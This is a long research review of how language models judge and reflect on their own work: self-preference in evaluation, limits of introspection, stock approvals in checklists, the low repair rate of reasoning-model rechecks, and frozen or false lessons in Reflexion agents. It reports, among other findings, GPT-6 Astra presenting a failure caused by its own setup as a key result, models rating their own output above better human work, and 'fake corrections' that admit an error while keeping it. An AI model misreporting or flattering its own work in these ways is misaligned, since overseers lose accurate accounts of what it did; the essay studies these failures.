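A model shows self-preference if it rates its own output above text that people judge equally good. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a 2024 post, described tests in which GPT-4 and two weaker models scored article summaries. All three showed the greatest self-preference when the alternative was a human-written summary, which was also the kind they could most easily tell apart from their own.

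A model may be responding more to the name attached to the work than to the work itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when a model was told it was a different model, its preference shifted to that other model. The bias also appeared when models evaluated job candidates, security software proposals and medical chatbots.

Reviewing one draft is different from choosing between two texts, and the evidence that models favor their own writing is weaker for revision. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four models write texts under rules that a program can check. When a draft broke a rule, the model could accept or reject an edit that the program had confirmed would fix it. Any tendency for the models to protect their own drafts was weak or absent. But the models were shown a specific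 correction, and a model that readily accepts a good correction might still approve the draft if nobody offered one.

Kumaran and colleagues' trivia tests of Gemma 3 27B, a 2025 model, come closer to showing how a model judges answers without help. Gemma was less likely to approve answers it had not written. That could reflect self-preference, or Gemma may have found its own wrong answers the most plausible, which is presumably why it gave them.

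The evidence on late-2026 models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tested six of them on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This shows that models still judge their own work too favorably, but it doesn't show why. A model may rank its own work higher because it can't see what makes the human work better, rather than because it favors itself. The models were also comparing pieces of work, not writing reviews.

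One failure from Epoch's earlier round of tests shows how a model can misjudge its own work without any comparison. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The number was accurate and specific, but the mistake was in the setup, which the model took for granted. A reviewer who asked only whether the write-up agreed with the data would have approved it.

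### What a model can tell about its own steps

When a model explains a mistake, for example by writing "I included 21 because I was listing multiples of 7", it makes a claim about how it arrived at its answer. If the model has no access to that process, it reconstructs the explanation from the text and from what usually causes such mistakes. Scientific American described a case in which Claude, asked how it had solved an equation, gave a textbook method that did not match its internal workings.

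Lindsey tested for access more directly by adding the representation of a known concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, generally did best and could sometimes name the concept. But Lindsey stressed that the ability was "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of introspection experiments and repeated several on a wide range of models. He called the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. Only developers can run these experiments on the models that are the most plausible candidates for introspection, so the question remains open for those models.

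A model's limited access to its own internal processes can explain why it gives a false reason for a mistake, but it explains much less about why the model approves its own work. To find the error in the divisor list, a model only needs to check whether 21 is even. It doesn't need to know why it wrote 21. Limited access also doesn't make approval more likely than criticism, since a model can make up a criticism as easily as a justification. These introspection experiments didn't test reviews of work, so applying their results to reflection is an inference.

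#### Signals that don't reach the text

A model's written verdict can also leave out information that its activations contain. *Latent Introspection* reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave answers denying that a concept had been injected into its earlier context, even though its activations contained clear signs of detection. Those signs weakened in the final layers. Adding accurate information to the prompt about how introspection might work raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The prompt therefore strongly affected how much of the information in the activations appeared in the model's answers.

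Something similar may hold for correctness. Researchers have trained small classifiers on models' activations to predict whether an answer is right, and have fine-tuned the models themselves to predict it. *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) notes that these methods generally produce better confidence estimates than prompting alone. If so, they may reveal more about whether an answer is right than the model's stock approval does.

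But Yax and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the internal signal is limited. They trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions like those in the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy. On other subjects, they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model's probability was concentrated on one answer. A model that would give the same wrong answer every time would then be confident in it. This would explain why models approve their own systematic errors, although the study tested predictions made before answering, not reviews of finished work.

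A model can also approve a particular piece of its work while underrating its abilities in general. In quick tests from December 2026, Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, found that recent frontier models underestimate their own capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated about the same score for themselves on a general capability index. The models barely changed their estimates when they had web access and could run code to test themselves.

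### Why the wording repeats

Qwen filled in its checklists with almost the same sentences for a financial report as for a household task. A plausible reason is that the checklist allowed it. Each of the five headings could be completed with a short verdict, such as "No contradictions with earlier steps" for "Consistency check". The model didn't have to name the steps it had compared, and no program rejected an entry without evidence. Huang didn't test this explanation by comparing the checklist with one that required a quotation or a calculation. The later discussion of specific and useful reflections covers prompts that do require them.

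#### Copying from the context

Language models tend to repeat text already in their context. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning to Break the Loop* that each repetition of a sentence makes the model more likely to repeat it again, especially if the sentence was likely to begin with. This effect would turn one stock approval into several, and it fits the loops in Huang's pilot.

Copying can't be the whole explanation, because a model has no earlier checklist to copy when it writes the first one in a run. On FinQA and QASPER, the audit covered an average of one checklist per run, and all of them were boilerplate. Separate runs share only the prompt text, so the similarity between their checklists must come from the prompt or from training.

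A model can copy its wording directly from the prompt. ChatGPT's "everything looks good" repeated a phrase from Self-Refine's worked example. An example that ends in approval can also influence the verdict, because it shows the model what a finished review looks like.

#### Training that favors typical text

Developers train most chat models partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that people tend to prefer familiar text, and that this preference narrows what models write. They model the reward that an answer y receives as its real quality plus a bonus for being typical:

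r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the model gave the answer before this training, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Training usually rewards the model while penalizing it for moving away from its starting point. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best policy for the model is:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

For two equally good answers, only the first factor matters. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so a wording that was twice as likely as another before training becomes four times as likely afterward. The ratio between every pair of wordings is squared in this way, so the most common wording becomes more likely relative to all the others.

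A model can report that a step contains no error in many equally acceptable ways, so this argument applies naturally to stock approvals. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested their account on tasks such as creative writing, but not on reflections. A direct test would compare one model's reviews before and after preference training. The argument also explains only why the wording converges, not why the verdict is favorable, since by the same reasoning unfavorable verdicts would be worded just as uniformly.

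#### What follows a check in the training data

Training text could also explain both the verdict and the wording. Suppose 95 of every 100 checks in a model's training text follow a sound step and end in approval. A model that learned to write an approval after every request for a check would predict the verdict correctly 95% of the time without examining anything. Reading the step would be more accurate, but it is much harder to learn, and training would offer only a small further reward for it.

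The 95% is an illustration, because nobody appears to have counted how often the checks in training data follow sound work. The nearest evidence is Tsui's count of words such as "wait", "however" and "hold on". In five widely used collections of instructions and answers, at least half of the examples had no such word, and at least 95% had no more than one. In two collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning traces are much longer, which must explain some of the difference, and a "however" often has nothing to do with a correction. Still, the first five collections gave models very few examples of a writer making a mistake and then catching it.

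Some experimental evidence supports the role of training data. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, the model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%. But he measured how often the model reached the right answer after a planted error, so the result doesn't show whether its reviews became less formulaic.

### Thinking and auditing in one stream

Fan Huang traces all the pilot's failures to one design mistake, asking the model to reason and review its reasoning in the same stream of text. On this account, the model has no explicit record of its state to inspect, and nothing separates its reasoning from its review. The reviews also come at fixed intervals, whether or not one is needed, and the model can comment on its state but can't change it.

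The pilot didn't vary these conditions, so it can't show which of them mattered. Some later results bear on whether separating the thinker from the auditor helps. If sharing a stream were the main problem, a separate auditor should do better, but gpt-4o-mini as a verifier did no better than the models did when critiquing their own answers. The comparison is not decisive, since gpt-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and the reported "false-positive" rates are hard to interpret. Huang also ran Self-Refine, which uses separate critique calls, on 300 problems. It averaged 13.4% across Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, versus 15.0% for a single pass of step-by-step reasoning. Both figures come from the pilot's questionable scoring, but they don't suggest that separate calls helped.

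Huang also built a more elaborate system that was meant to supply everything the checklist lacked. It kept a structured record of goals, assumptions, evidence and conflicts, and a controller decided when to inspect or change the record. This system also averaged 15.0%. But on 84% of the problems, the call meant to extract evidence for the record found none, and the system inspected or changed the record on at most 5% of the steps. The models therefore never had the conditions that Huang's explanation requires. A later version replaced the record with Python code for the AIME and FinQA problems and reached 28.0%. That gain shows that handing calculations to code helps, but it is little evidence of why the models approved their own work.

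The best-supported part of the explanation is the lack of an explicit record of the reasoning. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* reports that models located their own errors more accurately when they had written their reasoning as discrete steps rather than continuous text. The same model produced and checked the reasoning in both cases, so the improvement came from the form of the text being checked.

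## Checking inside the reasoning of trained reasoning models

Fan Huang blamed the checklist's failures on having a model reason and review its reasoning in one stream of text. Reasoning models also do both in one stream, but they check their work without being asked and solve much harder problems. DeepSeek-R1-0528, from May 2025, got 90% of its answers right on the 2024 AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 4% on AIME problems in Huang's main experiment. The checks may explain little of this difference, because a model can write "wait, let me verify" many times without correcting anything.

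### How training on answers produces checks

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *EDGE-GRPO*, describe. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward r that depends mainly on whether the final answer is right. Each response then receives an advantage:

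Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight responses are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The advantage is about 1.73 for each right response and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes tokens in the right responses more likely and tokens in the wrong ones less likely. If "wait, let me verify" appears more often in right responses than in wrong ones, the model will tend to write it more often.

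The program does not grade the check, so when the final answer is right, a check that caught a mistake earns the same credit as one that repeated a sound calculation. If all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

According to *Self-Verification Dilemma*, models reflect occasionally before reinforcement learning, usually to little effect, and the training makes them reflect far more often. In four reasoning models from 2025, reflective steps often made up around a third or more of a mathematical solution.

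### What happens after the first answer

In *First Try Matters* (October 2025), Kang, Deng and colleagues measured what these checks achieve. They tested eight reasoning models from 2025, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks, and collected 3,427 solutions from each model.

Kang and colleagues used a second language model to go through each solution line by line and mark every candidate answer, meaning a value that answered the question or would after a trivial step. A program then compared each candidate with the correct answer. They counted the text between two successive candidates as one reflection. Human reviewers checked 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted about 94% of them.

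More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The confirmatory share is probably somewhat inflated, because the second model was told to record every statement of an answer, including a boxed copy of one already given. Two adjacent lines with the same answer would therefore count as a reflection even if the reasoning model had checked nothing between them.

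The 2% figure also makes repair look rarer than it was. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, gets 80 right on the first answer, and writes five reflections after each. If one reflection corrects the answer on four of the 20 problems it got wrong, only 0.8% of its 500 reflections are corrective, but it has repaired 20% of its errors. The repair rate among wrong answers is the useful figure, as with the conditional rates discussed earlier.

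Kang and colleagues don't report how often the eight models fixed a wrong first answer, but their appendix lists the accuracy of first and final answers. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong gives a net repair rate, which counts wrong answers fixed minus right answers broken. Averaged over the five benchmarks, this net rate ranges from about 7% to 19% across the models. The actual repair rate must be at least this high, since any broken answers lower the net rate.

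The average hides large differences between benchmarks, as the results for two of the models show. The accuracy columns give the percentages of first and final answers that were right.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Net repair | DeepSeek-R1-0528 accuracy | Net repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 → 82.1 | 2% | 89.6 → 90.0 | 4% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 → 70.8 | 9% | 85.8 → 86.2 | 3% |
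| AMC | 91.6 → 92.8 | 14% | 96.4 → 95.8 | net loss |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7 → 80.3 | 28% | 78.4 → 82.6 | 19% |
| Math500 | 92.2 → 97.4 | 67% | 95.2 → 98.4 | 67% |

On Math500, the easiest of the five benchmarks, both models seem to have corrected at least two thirds of their wrong first answers. Some of these corrections may be artifacts, because if the model extracting the answers mistook an intermediate value for an answer, the program would record a wrong first answer followed by a correction. Only 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers on Math500 counted as wrong, so an extraction error rate of about 6% could account for many of these. On AIME, where more of the first answers were wrong, Qwen3-8B seldom recovered.

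The models also gave more candidate answers on easier problems. Magistral Small averaged 9.3 candidates per solution on Math500 and 3.9 on the harder AIME 2024. The models therefore did most of their rechecking on problems where their first answers were likely to be right.

### Training on longer chains of checks

Training on reflections makes models more accurate, which is odd if reflections change so few answers. Kang and colleagues investigated this by shortening solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B. They chose solutions in which the correct answer appeared more than six times, cut them after anywhere from the first to the sixth candidate answer, and had the original model write a final response from there. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024, on each version.

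All the training sets had 28 million tokens, so the set cut at the sixth candidate had only 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 for the set cut at the first. Even so, with Qwen3-8B's solutions, training on the longer chains led to accuracy 4.05 points higher on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later reflections for 0.3. With DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the gain was 3.8 points, and reflections contributed 1.15 of them, close to a third.

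Kang and colleagues suggest that a long chain of checks shows the student model several ways to solve the same problem. Even a second derivation that only confirms an answer can help the student learn how to derive it.

These examples gave the student models little practice in fixing mistakes, since most of the checks probably confirmed an answer that was already right. A further experiment therefore varied the share of training solutions with a successful correction from 0% to 100%, but this made no consistent difference. After a wrong candidate, the chance that the next one was right stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen. Tsui's fine-tuning on reasoning traces greatly reduced the blind spot for planted errors, but he compared models with and without such training, whereas all of Kang and colleagues' student models had it.

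Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after it. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while reflections added 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. A later section covers training that rewards the correction itself.

### Double-checking without a diagnosis

The content of the checks may explain why they fix so little. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning into 17 categories within five groups: analysis, inference, judgment, suggestion and reflection. People labeled 9,841 of the steps, and a language model labeled the rest.

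The reflection group has four categories, which the divisor problem can illustrate:

- Self-monitoring looks for errors: "Let me check the list again."
- Causal attribution explains a failure or success: "I included 21 because I was listing multiples of 7."
- Counterfactual thinking considers what would have happened otherwise: "If I had listed only even numbers, 21 would not be here."
- Strategy regulation changes the approach: "I'll test each entry for evenness before counting."

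Chen and colleagues found that self-monitoring was much more common than the other kinds of reflection. In one of the uncommon good examples, the model found that a region of area 288 could not fit inside a triangle of area 81. It traced the contradiction to coordinates taken from code for drawing the figure, stopped relying on them, and started over. More often, the models restarted without identifying what had gone wrong. The counts for the rarest kinds of reflection are less certain because the automatic labels matched people's labels less well for those kinds.

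After giving an answer, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and QwQ often double-checked it. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers this way, all by changing the format. These corrections look like the apparent ones in *The Calibration Floor*, where a model restated the same answer in a form that the scoring program could read. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong.

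#### The 43 repaired failures

Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the text after the first wrong answer and used instructions and worked examples to prompt the model for the three rarer kinds of reflection. The model reached the right answer in 43 cases (69%).

This is a far better result than Zhang and colleagues got when they added short prompts such as "Wait!" and "Something is wrong here" to wrong answers. Most of their models fixed fewer than 5% of these answers, and none fixed more than 10%. But the models had only 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters, so the difference can't be attributed to the prompts alone.

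Chen and colleagues report no trial of the intervention on right answers. They chose only known failures, which gave them information a user would not have and left no right answers for the intervention to make wrong. The model may also infer from a request to explain a failure that there was one. The missing trial matters a great deal for a model as accurate as DeepSeek-R1, which got 810 of 931 AIME problems right in their data. Fixing 69% of the other 121 would add about 84 right answers, so the intervention would lower accuracy if it made more than about 10% of the right answers wrong.

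The experiment also has no control in which the models simply tried again. In all 62 cases the first continuation had failed, and another might have succeeded by chance in some of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which kind of reflection helped.

Part of this pattern may already be changing. In MiniMax-M2, a model from late 2025, self-monitoring was more common in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, unlike in the earlier models. MiniMax-M2 still rarely diagnosed the causes of its errors.

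### Removing the checks

If a check never affects the answer, removing it should save tokens without reducing accuracy. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (June 2025), Liu, Shen and colleagues tried removing what they call self-affirmation reflections. These are redundant steps that affirm earlier content, often after the model has got it right. A typical one begins "Wait, let me double-check" and ends "Yes, that's correct."

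Liu and colleagues found that when a model began one of these reflections with "Wait", it had usually given that word a lower probability than when it began other kinds. When they had the model continue several times from the same point, it sometimes moved on with the solution instead. They therefore blocked "wait" whenever its probability fell below a chosen threshold.

Later work has removed checks in other ways. Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* describes a program that detects the start of a recheck and inserts a sentence beginning "This result does not require further checking", in effect writing a stock approval for the model. A selective version does this only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar recorded rechecks had found nothing wrong.

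The table compares these methods on two Qwen3 models from 2025. The benchmarks overlap but are not identical.

| What was removed | Model | Change in length | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything after the first answer | Qwen3-8B | −29.9% | −3.8 |
| Every detected recheck | Qwen3-8B | −11.4% | −1.4 |
| Rechecks likely to be unnecessary | Qwen3-8B | −8.6% | +0.5 |
| "Wait" at a probability below 0.9 | Qwen3-32B | −8.4% | −0.6 |

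The loss from stopping at the first answer is close to the 3.5 points that Kang and colleagues attributed to this model's later reflections. The rare corrections therefore measurably improve accuracy, even though most of the surrounding text can be removed. Across three models, removing every recheck lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, although GPT-5 had classed roughly 85% to 95% of rechecks as confirmatory. Removing rechecks selectively changed average accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.6 points.

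Liu and colleagues' headline savings were 8.4% to 18.7% across five models, while average accuracy changed by less than one point. These figures use a threshold of 0.9 for two models and 0.7 for the other three, out of five thresholds they tried on the same problems. They also found that a threshold of about 0.3 best separated self-affirmation from other reflections, but at that setting the savings were only 0.6% to 6.5%. Most of the larger savings therefore came from blocking other reflections too. At a threshold of 0.9, all five models lost 1.6 to 4.1 points of accuracy on AIME 2024.

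### Do the checks steer the reasoning?

Kang and colleagues counted only what came after a candidate answer, so their figures leave out any mistake a model caught before its first one. Lee and colleagues looked at these earlier checks in their 2026 study of reasoning traces. When a model checked a step and explicitly corrected it, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. Of the corrected steps, 20% were used in deriving a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. These checks clearly did some good, although many of the steps the models replaced were already right.

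Results are worse when models try entirely new solutions. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first solution in a reasoning trace with the later ones, using five open-weight models on AIME 2025 and a set of graduate-level science questions. Their figures imply that later solutions corrected about 1% to 8% of wrong first solutions. On both tests, every model followed a right first solution with a wrong one more often than it did the reverse.

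This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-8B's final answers on AIME 2025 were more accurate than its first ones. The results probably differ because the two studies measured different things. A model can try a second approach, get a wrong result, and still give its first answer as the final one. Jiang and colleagues' figures therefore show that the later attempts were poor, but not that they made the final answer wrong.

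Jiang and colleagues also inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that its reasoning contained an error. During the first solution, the model corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. In another 32.4%, it made what they call a fake correction, changing the text but continuing with the same faulty logic. During later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%, leaving fewer than 5% real corrections. Many of the fake corrections would have looked real to a reader who saw only the sentence admitting the mistake.

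*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a way to estimate how much each reasoning step affects the answer. Many steps were "decorative", with almost no effect, and were mixed in with steps that mattered. The estimates are approximate and may miss some ways a step contributes.

Words like "wait" and "hmm" are an even weaker sign that a model is checking its reasoning. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked these and similar words in two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the models could still verify and revise their work. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, improved on three of four benchmarks but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on grade-school word problems.

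Those improvements may have little to do with reflection. Yu and colleagues limited each response to 4,096 tokens, so anything that made the model more concise could have helped it finish within the limit. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the same 7-billion-parameter model used an average of 13,782 tokens on AIME 2024 and scored 50.8%, compared with 21.6% under the 4,096-token limit. The list of blocked words also included "I", "we" and "let", so the experiment changed the models' general style as well as their reflections.

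#### Changes of approach

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied cases where a model abandons one strategy for another partway through. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models from 2024 with GRPO and examined more than a million solutions saved at different stages. These shifts appeared in about 6% of solutions, and did not become more common as training went on.

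In the smallest model, 2.6% of solutions with a shift in approach were correct, compared with 16.4% of the rest. Much of this gap comes from sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved and on which it shifted most often. On mathematics alone, the gap was 18 points, and it shrank to about eight after d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro accounted for differences between problems. The remaining gap doesn't show that the shifts did harm, since a model may change its approach because the current one is already failing.

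They then made the same model reconsider every answer, right or wrong, by asking again with a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, about 23% of each group, so the model was about as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Accuracy rose because two thirds of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that started with more than about half of its answers right would have lost accuracy.

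## Reflections saved as lessons for later attempts

A check inside a model's reasoning affects one answer, but a reflection saved as a lesson, as in Reflexion, can enter the prompts of many later attempts. If the lesson is false, it can also keep the agent from discovering the error. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a web service always fails with a certain setting, stops using that setting, and so never sees the call succeed with it.

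A lesson can do harm even if it is true as worded. *Hippo* (2026), a paper on a memory system for agents, describes a task in which an agent had to list a user's code repositories with more than 100 stars. The right answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lesson could see that answer and advised returning "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson and returned "N/A", although the right answers named repositories. It failed all eight attempts at each task. After the developers hid the answer from the lesson writer and filtered out lucky successes, the new lesson told the agent to sort the repositories by stars and verify the counts, and the agent succeeded in all 24 attempts. The developers made both changes at once, so the comparison doesn't show which one improved the lesson.

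### Lessons that stop changing

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for false lessons in published logs of Reflexion agents. They use the term "memory confabulation" for a false account of the task that an agent stores and keeps acting on, even though each new attempt begins with the correct task description. To find memories that had stopped developing, they defined the Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR):

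RRR = (lessons after the first that nearly copy an earlier lesson) / (number of lessons − 1)

A lesson counts as a near copy of another if a string-matching program rates their similarity at 0.85 or higher, where 1 means identical. A memory counts as "frozen" if its RRR is at least 0.5.

Suppose an agent fails five times and writes a lesson after each failure. The second and fourth lessons repeat the first almost word for word, the third suggests searching a different room, and the fifth suggests a new order of steps. Two of the four lessons after the first are near-copies, so the RRR is 0.5 and the memory counts as frozen.

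The RRR measures how much an agent repeats its wording, regardless of whether its reflections are correct. It is high when an agent keeps writing the same sound advice because it keeps failing to follow it, and low when an agent rewords a false diagnosis each time.

The main logs came from GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The agent needed at least one lesson on 50 of the tasks, and its memory froze on 16 of those (32%). Tasks with frozen memories took an average of 7.6 trials to solve, versus 1.5 for the rest, and the rank correlation between RRR and trials was 0.81. Part of this relationship is built into the measure, because an agent that fails only once writes one lesson, which has no earlier lesson to repeat. Each further failure adds a lesson and gives later ones more text to match.

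Dixit and colleagues then checked whether the 121 lessons on the 16 frozen tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. None did. One task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its lessons discussed a tomato and a microwave.

### Does pass/fail feedback cause false lessons?

Dixit and colleagues blame the problem noted earlier, that a bare "failed" doesn't identify the faulty step. The model still has to write a lesson, so it makes up a plausible cause. A failed unit test, by contrast, identifies an input the program handled wrongly.

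A lesson with a wrong diagnosis can still help if it preserves a useful fact. In an example published by Shinn and colleagues in 2023, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on the first desk, picked up the mug, walked to a second desk that had no lamp, and tried to use the lamp there. After the attempt failed, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, which was not the problem. But the lesson also recorded that the lamp was on the first desk. On the next attempt, the agent went there, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded.

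To test the hypothesis, Dixit and colleagues compared four kinds of task from the Reflexion logs:

| Task | Feedback | Frozen | Average RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | Pass/fail | 16 of 50 (32%) | 0.64 |
| WebShop, online shopping | Pass/fail | 55 of 67 (82%) | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA, multi-step questions | Pass/fail | 46 of 100 (46%) | 0.059 |
| HumanEval, programming | Unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) | 0.59 |

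The HotpotQA row doesn't belong in this comparison because neither of its figures measures repetition. In the text, Dixit and colleagues treat the average RRR of 0.059 as the rate at which the agent corrected wrong answers, and the 46 "frozen" questions are those it never answered correctly in seven trials. If 0.059 were a repetition rate, the lessons would hardly ever have repeated, which is hard to reconcile with 46% of memories being frozen. Dixit and colleagues also compare 0.059 with ALFWorld's 0.64 and WebShop's 0.83 as if those were correction rates too, which reverses the meaning of those two figures.

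The other three rows only weakly support the hypothesis. The difference between 16 of 50 and 4 of 23 could easily be chance. The two remaining pass/fail tasks differ by 50 percentage points, much more than ALFWorld differs from programming, so something besides the type of feedback must matter.

In 2023, Shinn and colleagues had already tested Reflexion on 100 shopping requests in WebShop. They stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They blamed the task, which required precise and varied search queries that the agent didn't come up with. Dixit and colleagues instead blame the feedback, having found that 121 of the 218 lessons in the frozen WebShop memories described a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which requirement on size, color or price the item had failed to meet. The two explanations are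 compatible, since an agent that doesn't know which requirement it missed also doesn't know how to change its search.

A better test varies the feedback while keeping the task the same. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model that kept notes as it worked through financial questions. When labeling terms in financial documents, it scored 70.7% without notes and 76.7% when the model writing the notes could see the correct answers. Notes written without the answers slightly lowered the score, to 67.3%. But on financial calculations, notes raised the score from 67.5% to 76.5% with the correct answers and to 78.5% without them. The quality of the feedback therefore seems to matter on some tasks and not on others.

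Shinn and colleagues also varied the feedback GPT-4 received on 50 hard programming problems. The model solved 60% on its own and 52% when it reflected without running tests. With tests but no written reflection it again solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. The 52% and 68% results each differ from the 60% baseline by only four problems, but the pattern suggests reflection and tests were useful mainly in combination.

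### Extracting the failures with a program

A program may be able to identify the failed step when the model can't. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" when an action has no effect, so Dixit and colleagues wrote a program to search each record for these messages and for repeated actions. The program added the failures it found to the reflection prompt, and the model had to explain them and write a new plan.

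The table shows how this and several alternatives performed on the 16 frozen tasks, with up to ten trials per task. The "quoted step" prompt required the model to quote the failed action and the household's response before giving a cause.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Lessons naming the right object | Average RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs, GPT-3.5 | 0 as reported | 0 of 121 | 0.64 |
| No saved lessons, GPT-3.5 | 2 | – | – |
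| Quoted step, GPT-3.5 | 2 | – | – |
| Failures extracted by program, GPT-3.5 | 3 | 134 of 156 (86%) | 0.10 |
| Ordinary Reflexion, GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 142 of 142 (100%) | 0.53 |

With the extracted failures, repetition fell sharply, but the agent solved only one task that it couldn't solve without lessons. Naming the right object is also a poor measure of diagnosis, because the new prompt restated the task and told the model to name the exact objects, which could account for most of the increase in correct names. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, named the object in every lesson without this help and still solved only two tasks. The agent also sometimes copied the numbered plans from GPT-4o-mini's lessons into the household as commands and got "Nothing happens" in reply.

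The programming results were no better. When the prompt included the failed test, the agent still solved two of the four frozen problems, the same number as before. On the two problems where it wrote lessons, RRR rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00. Dixit and colleagues report that average RRR fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but that average includes zeros for the two problems the agent solved on the first attempt, without writing any lessons.

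#### What the original agent solved

The figure of zero tasks solved in the original logs conflicts with the paper's other results. Dixit and colleagues list how many trials the original agent took to solve each of the 16 tasks. The counts range from 2 to 14, and 12 are within the ten-trial limit. Shinn and colleagues also reported that Reflexion solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks. If the listed trial counts are right, the agent with frozen lessons did far better than any of the alternatives.

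This also undermines the claim that removing the lessons proved they were harmful. Dixit and colleagues base that claim on two tasks that took seven and eight trials in the original logs but only one in the new runs without memory. If "one" means the first attempt, the lack of lessons can't explain the success, because an ordinary Reflexion agent has no lessons on its first attempt either. They also conclude that the agent couldn't solve the other 14 tasks with or without memory, but the original agent apparently solved one of them in two trials.

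A change in the model or the setup between 2023 and the new runs could account for these results. Or the logs may have been numbered differently from the task files, whose names Dixit and colleagues used to identify the correct objects. A log about heating a tomato might then have been compared with a mug task. This would explain why none of the 121 lessons named the right object, and how the agent still solved so many tasks. The task descriptions in the original logs would show whether this happened. Until someone checks them, the repetition is better established than the claim that the agent forgot its task.

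### Lessons in the models of 2026

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models invent causes. The study tested 11 current models on 256 made-up tasks, each with a choice of two tools. One tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its recorded runs and the other in 50% to 70%. In the most important condition, an agent had chosen the better tool but the run had failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson about that run, using the instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run.

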